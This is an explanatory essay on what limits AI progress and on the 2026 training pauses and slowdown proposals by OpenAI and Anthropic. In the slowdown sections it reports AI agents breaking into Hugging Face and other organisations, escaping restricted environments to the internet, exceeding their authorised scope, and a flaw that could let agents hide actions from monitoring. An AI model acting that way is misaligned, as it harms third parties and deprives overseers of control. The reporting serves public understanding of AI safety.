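High scores also don't mean a model can do a whole job. In November, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, as listed in its *Our latest work*. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index.

### Electricity, memory chips and data

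The largest AI data centres now draw close to a gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. The price of that electricity is not much of an obstacle. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt costs about $530 million a year, while a data centre of that size costs tens of billions of dollars to build and fill with chips. Operators could pay several times the normal price for electricity.

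Getting power and permission for data centres quickly is hard. Cunningham and colleagues, citing *The Economist*, report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Still, Epoch AI finds that companies can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years, and it expects the largest to have more than twice the computing capacity of today's largest by January 2028. So far, electricity has affected where and how companies build more than it has slowed building overall.

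AI chips also need a special type of fast memory, which only three companies make in quantity. Two of them, SK Hynix and Micron, had sold their entire 2026 output before the year began. But Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity alone grew 2.6-fold. Running agents also depends on memory and the links between chips, so the shortage has not stopped memory performance from improving, though it has probably raised prices. A new memory factory takes several years to build, so a sudden rise in demand could still cause delays.

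The total supply of AI chips sets a firmer limit. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while training compute has grown about fivefold a year. Developers have closed part of the gap by training for longer, but better chips and algorithms appear during a run, so one that lasts too long is out of date when it ends. Developers can also give a single run a larger share of the world's chips, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out that this share cannot keep rising indefinitely. If training compute grew only as fast as the supply of chips after that, its growth would fall to 2.5-fold a year, a little over half the present rate on a logarithmic scale.

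Running out of data is an older worry. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public text written by people between 2026 and 2032. Since then, developers have relied more on text that models produce and on problems with checkable answers. That works well in mathematics and programming, but it is less clear what could replace human data in fields where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

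### The cost of further scaling

The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum of his essays on AI and compute. Part of his reasoning is that companies made large gains from training models by rewarding correct solutions while this was still a small part of the total training cost. A tenfold increase in this kind of training raises the total cost by only 9 percent if it starts at 1 percent of the budget, but makes the total 5.5 times as high if it starts at half.

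Budgets cannot keep growing at their present rate for long either. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is rising fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. Three more years at that rate would bring its computing bill to about $2.6 trillion a year, roughly 8 percent of the American economy. Spending will have to slow well before then unless AI earns or produces an enormous amount.

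Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much slower growth in compute would delay AI progress. They used OpenAI's projections, in which its compute grows at about the usual rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would complete month-long tasks half of the time by 2029 if the old trend continued, but not until 2033 with the slowdown. For success 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years. The delays are more informative than the dates, because the length of tasks AI can complete has recently grown faster than the seven-month doubling they assumed. They also assumed that AI researchers could not make up for a shortage of chips.

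This would be a cost limit and would depend on how useful AI turns out to be. If each generation of models earns enough to pay for the next, spending can grow until AI takes up a large share of the economy. Investors may stop sooner if customers find the models good enough, as passengers did with airliners.

### LeCun's doubt about language models

Yann LeCun, who developed some of the first practical neural networks, thinks more spending will not be enough to reach human-level intelligence. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) quotes him as calling large language models "not a viable path" to it. In his view, they learn from text and lack the understanding of the physical world that a child picks up by watching and touching things. If he is right, missing knowledge is what limits progress here.

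LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each step has a chance e of going irreparably wrong, an answer of n steps is right with probability

(1 − e)^n

If a model made an error in 1 percent of steps and could never correct it, a 100-step answer would be right 37 percent of the time and a 500-step answer less than 1 percent of the time. But reasoning models often correct their mistakes, and a coding agent can run its program and fix whatever fails. The length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, has grown from minutes to many hours, which would be hard to explain if errors compounded this way.

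His point about the physical world is harder to dismiss. Epoch AI's index and METR's tasks mostly cover work on a computer, where a model trained on text does best. Rapid progress on them doesn't show that the same methods will produce a robot that can cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### AI doing AI research

These limits would matter less if AI could take over the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff wrote their code themselves until 2023. Chatbots then began to supply short pieces of it, and from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited entire files.

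A chart from OpenAI, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 worth in late August. The chart doesn't measure how much faster researchers make discoveries with these agents.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the help is enough for progress to keep speeding up by itself, with no further growth in staff or computing power. Better models speed up research, the research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms produce better models. The process sustains itself if

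return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of efficiency on AI > 1

They set the first term at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, meaning a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to Epoch AI's index. The middle term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15 percent more productive.

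For the actual figure they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. The best Claude model had gained 16 points since February 2025, when such tools had no clear benefit. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is

4^(1/16) = 1.09

or 9 percent a point. The feedback was therefore not strong enough to sustain itself, although Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

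The result is uncertain because the first term depends on disputed estimates of efficiency. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, while research effort triples, the first term is about 2.1. The threshold then falls to between 7 and 8 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. But the engineers probably overestimated their gains. Technical workers in a METR survey reported only 1.4- to twofold improvements. Even a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be 4 percent a point, which is too low on either estimate of efficiency.

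Even a strong feedback effect could run out. If training a model required two calculations of equal cost and AI could improve only one of them, the total cost could fall by at most half. Some parts of the work also have natural limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Cunningham and Shetty compare today's agents to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches.

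By Nelson's test, AI research should advance quickly, because researchers can run many software experiments cheaply and judge the results within hours. The same conditions help AI agents, which do best where answers are easy to check. The largest experiments meet these conditions less well. Many ideas that work in a small model fail in a big one, and finding out can take weeks on thousands of chips. If those tests limit the pace of research, a company with a million AI researchers would still have to wait for computing power.

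Two economists who worked on the feedback study conclude in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any of these bottlenecks is not overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Better estimates would require figures that AI companies have mostly kept private, including how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and AI agents.

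## Decisions to slow AI, and how forecasts treat them

Chips, money and ideas limit how fast AI companies can improve their models. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also held back work they could have done, because they thought it unsafe to continue at the same speed.

| When | What stopped | For how long | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Its agents had attacked another company |
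| August | OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind | Until August 28 | The same attack |
| August | Anthropic's external hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations |
| September | OpenAI's training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | 11 days | A model had reached the internet |
| September | OpenAI's planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
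| November | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | No incident; the company wanted better security and alignment |

### What OpenAI stopped and restarted

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. During the pause, it attacked its own research environments to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring.

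The largest run stayed on hold after the two weeks. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company restarted the large run on August 28, after meeting new safety and security requirements.

OpenAI also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because the model was so good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously held back one of its own models for that reason. OpenAI announced the slowdown on August 7, and selected customers began to get the model less than four weeks later.

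The September pause was shorter but covered more. OpenAI's later account puts its start 11 days before October 1, on September 20, the same day a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Early reports gave a different background. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reported that the decision came a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites during the summer.

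OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1. It did not announce this until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On October 22, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research published a separate review of OpenAI's systems. One weakness they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

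In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. But OpenAI continued the series, and by November Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. In early December OpenAI agreed to offer its Astra models to more developers and businesses through a SpaceX-owned coding tool, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

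### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and better protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from improving models' capabilities to working on safety. Smaller research runs continue, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026). The delay was still in force in early December.

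Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is a quarter of a 6-month lead and an eighth of a 12-month lead.

Outsiders cannot check the delay directly. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts. But it reports that the company disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the share prospectus it filed on October 26. A false statement there could have serious legal consequences, so the delay is probably real.

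The pause's effect on progress is much less certain. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. If so, the company may have lost little. It released new models on September 22 and November 9, so neither the pause nor its August measures stopped its products from improving.

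Anthropic held back a finished model for longer than any of the training pauses lasted. Amodei wrote in October that the company had kept Mythos from general release from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. However, a company can keep using a model internally while withholding it from customers, so a late release need not slow research.

### Reasons to keep going

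Anthropic used to promise to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. It dropped that promise in February 2026, Axios notes. Semafor reported at the time that under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives a numerical argument against stopping alone. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if it develops advanced AI quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then make things worse, even though a 20 percent chance of disaster is terrible. The logic is sound, but every company can believe it is the careful one, and then they will all keep going. The argument also applies only to a pause long enough to lose the lead. Anthropic's six-week delay may be too short for that, so it is compatible with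 the company's weaker promise.

Other executives were less worried. Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to the news site ETV Bharat. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

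President Trump rejected any slowdown. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News, and the Associated Press reported that he promised never to "stifle" AI.

Competition with China affects even those who want to slow AI down. Amodei says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. For the same reason, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not say whether he would want an indefinite pause if China and everyone else joined it.

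### Proposals for a slower pace

Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) links to an open letter with the same aim, *Pacing the Frontier*, and gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI had made progress much faster since about the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that such a group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

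He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then could barely act on their own, so studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are capable enough to learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

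His plan would begin with outside evaluators working inside each company with employee-level access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. According to thezvi, the companies have since given evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

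Governments have done less about the pace of AI development. On September 29, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. A few days earlier, the United States had announced a continuing dialogue with China on AI and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents. These arrangements cover oversight and communication rather than speed, though they could make a later limit easier to check and negotiate.

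In November Amodei proposed a law that would go further, requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successor. If a company now produces such a model every six months and could do nothing useful while it waited, each generation would take eight or nine months, and progress would slow by a quarter to a third. In practice, staff could keep working with the previous model, so the effect would be smaller. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, with an exemption for safety research. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself will decide what counts as safety research.

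OpenAI published a different proposal on the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wants AI companies to agree on limits to how much more intelligent than people their systems may become, and to raise those limits as safety methods improve. To set the first limits the company suggests using perplexity, together with other tests, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

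perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. If p is always one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. Better models have lower perplexity.

Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that developers already calculate. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist admits it is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Missing those gains is a serious weakness, because reasoning models have improved more than twice as fast as others on Epoch AI's index. A limit on perplexity alone would leave companies free to pursue this faster kind of progress.

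According to Diario TI, the plans differ mainly in who decides. OpenAI would rely on an agreement between companies, whereas Amodei wants public agencies or licensed evaluators to be able to block the training or release of a model.

### How much one company's pause can achieve

The pauses are good evidence that AI companies can stop valuable work at short notice. Progress on the affected models stopped because the companies paused it, not because of a physical limit, and it resumed when they allowed it.

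These pauses are much weaker evidence about a long slowdown, because each company decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough, and its rivals kept working. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it does not know whether other companies follow similar standards.

A simple model shows why rivals matter so much. Suppose a second developer is some months behind the leader, learns nothing from it, and keeps going at the same speed when the leader stops. The most advanced AI in the world is then delayed by

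delay = the smaller of the pause and the leader's lead

If the leading company is three months ahead, a six-week pause delays the frontier by six weeks, but a one-year pause delays it by only three months, because its rival catches up after three months and keeps going. A pause by the company in second place doesn't delay the frontier at all.

The model also applies to countries. If every American company stopped and Chinese developers were 6 to 12 months behind, the delay would be at most 6 to 12 months, however long the Americans waited. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. By his own estimate of the lead, American companies could not provide most of that unless China also slowed down or their lead grew.

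The assumption that the rival learns nothing from the leader is too strong. Some Chinese developers train their models partly on the output of American models, a practice called distillation. If American progress stopped, Chinese progress might slow too, making the delay longer than the model implies.

For the pauses that have already ended, even a generous estimate of the delay is small. The best score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by 14 points a year. If all progress everywhere had stopped during OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses, the loss would have been

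14 × 25 ÷ 365 = 1.0 point

The true loss must be smaller, since other companies carried on and OpenAI stopped only part of its work.

### Restrictions on chips and data centres

Governments can also slow AI by limiting its supplies, even without deciding that it should advance more slowly. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. But in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell one of its more powerful chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. A year later Nvidia faced a new push in Congress for tighter controls, and Amodei supports three bills that would impose them.

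Export controls probably change who has the chips more than how many exist. When chips are scarce, a manufacturer that cannot sell to a Chinese company can usually find another buyer. The controls therefore slow Chinese developers and leave more chips for everyone else. In the simple model, this would increase the American lead and make a longer American pause possible, but the United States could just as easily continue at full speed.

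States and towns have acted for more local reasons, such as noise, water and electricity bills. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year. Texas passed a law the same year requiring very large new electricity users to be ready to reduce their consumption in an emergency. A developer banned from one town can build elsewhere, so such rules slow AI only if many places adopt them or if finding a new site takes a long time.

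Decisions that slow AI are easy to mistake for technical limits. If a data centre waits two years for power because residents' opposition delayed a power station or transmission line, the delay is partly a choice, and a different council or legislature could shorten it. An observer may still record it as a shortage of electricity.

### What forecasts assume about choice

Any forecast of AI progress depends on an assumption about whether people will slow it down. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes dates for the automation of AI research, assumes that progress will be as fast as is technically feasible. Its dates, which are conditional on that assumption, are useful for judging how soon safeguards might be needed, but a reader who thinks a slowdown is possible should expect the milestones to arrive later, on average, than the published dates.

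The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with good records as forecasters. In results published in June 2026, its median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050. The institute's definition is demanding, since the AI must outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

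As worded, that question is about when such AI will actually exist, so an expert who expects a long international pause should give a later date. But the median doesn't show how much delay the panel expected, or whether most members considered it. The panel answered in April and May, before the attack on Hugging Face and the pauses that followed.

The two groups' dates differ partly because the groups use different milestones and disagree about technical progress, so the gap is not an estimate of the effect of policy. The institute says that recent results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates how fast AI is improving.

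An example with invented numbers shows how a forecaster can keep the technical question separate from the political one. Suppose that at the end of 2026 someone thinks there is a 40 percent chance of a certain milestone by the end of 2028 if nobody slows AI down. If the milestone is equally likely to arrive at any moment until it does, the chance after a given time is

chance = 1 − e^(−rate × years)

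A 40 percent chance over two years corresponds to a rate of about 0.26 a year. If a slowdown halved this rate to 0.13, the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2028 would fall to about 23 percent. This is more than half of 40 percent because two years at the halved rate are equivalent to one year at the original rate, and the first year accounts for slightly more than half of the original two-year chance.

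If the forecaster thinks the slowdown is as likely as not, the overall forecast is the average:

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 23% = about 31%

Pauses as short as those of 2026 would change a forecast much less than a lasting slowdown would. OpenAI's two general training pauses and Anthropic's planned six-week pause add up to 67 days. If the whole industry stopped for that long during the two years and then returned to full speed, the chance would fall from 40 percent to 37 percent.

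The calculation above also treats the slowdown as independent of how fast AI is advancing, which is probably wrong. OpenAI's July and September pauses followed incidents that weaker models could hardly have caused. Suppose the full-speed chance is equally likely to be 60 percent or 20 percent, so the average is still 40. If a slowdown is equally likely in either case, the overall forecast is about 32 percent. If fear of rapid progress makes it happen only in the 60 percent case, the forecast is about 28 percent. The slowdown is no more likely overall, but it now prevents some of the earliest arrivals.

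Forecasters could make this clear by publishing the probability of a deliberate slowdown, along with their forecasts with and without one. One forecaster might reach 31 percent by expecting slow technical progress and no deliberate slowdown, and another by expecting faster progress and even odds of a slowdown. If governments and companies then convincingly ruled out a slowdown, the first forecaster should stay at 31 percent, while the second should move to their no-slowdown forecast of 40 percent.
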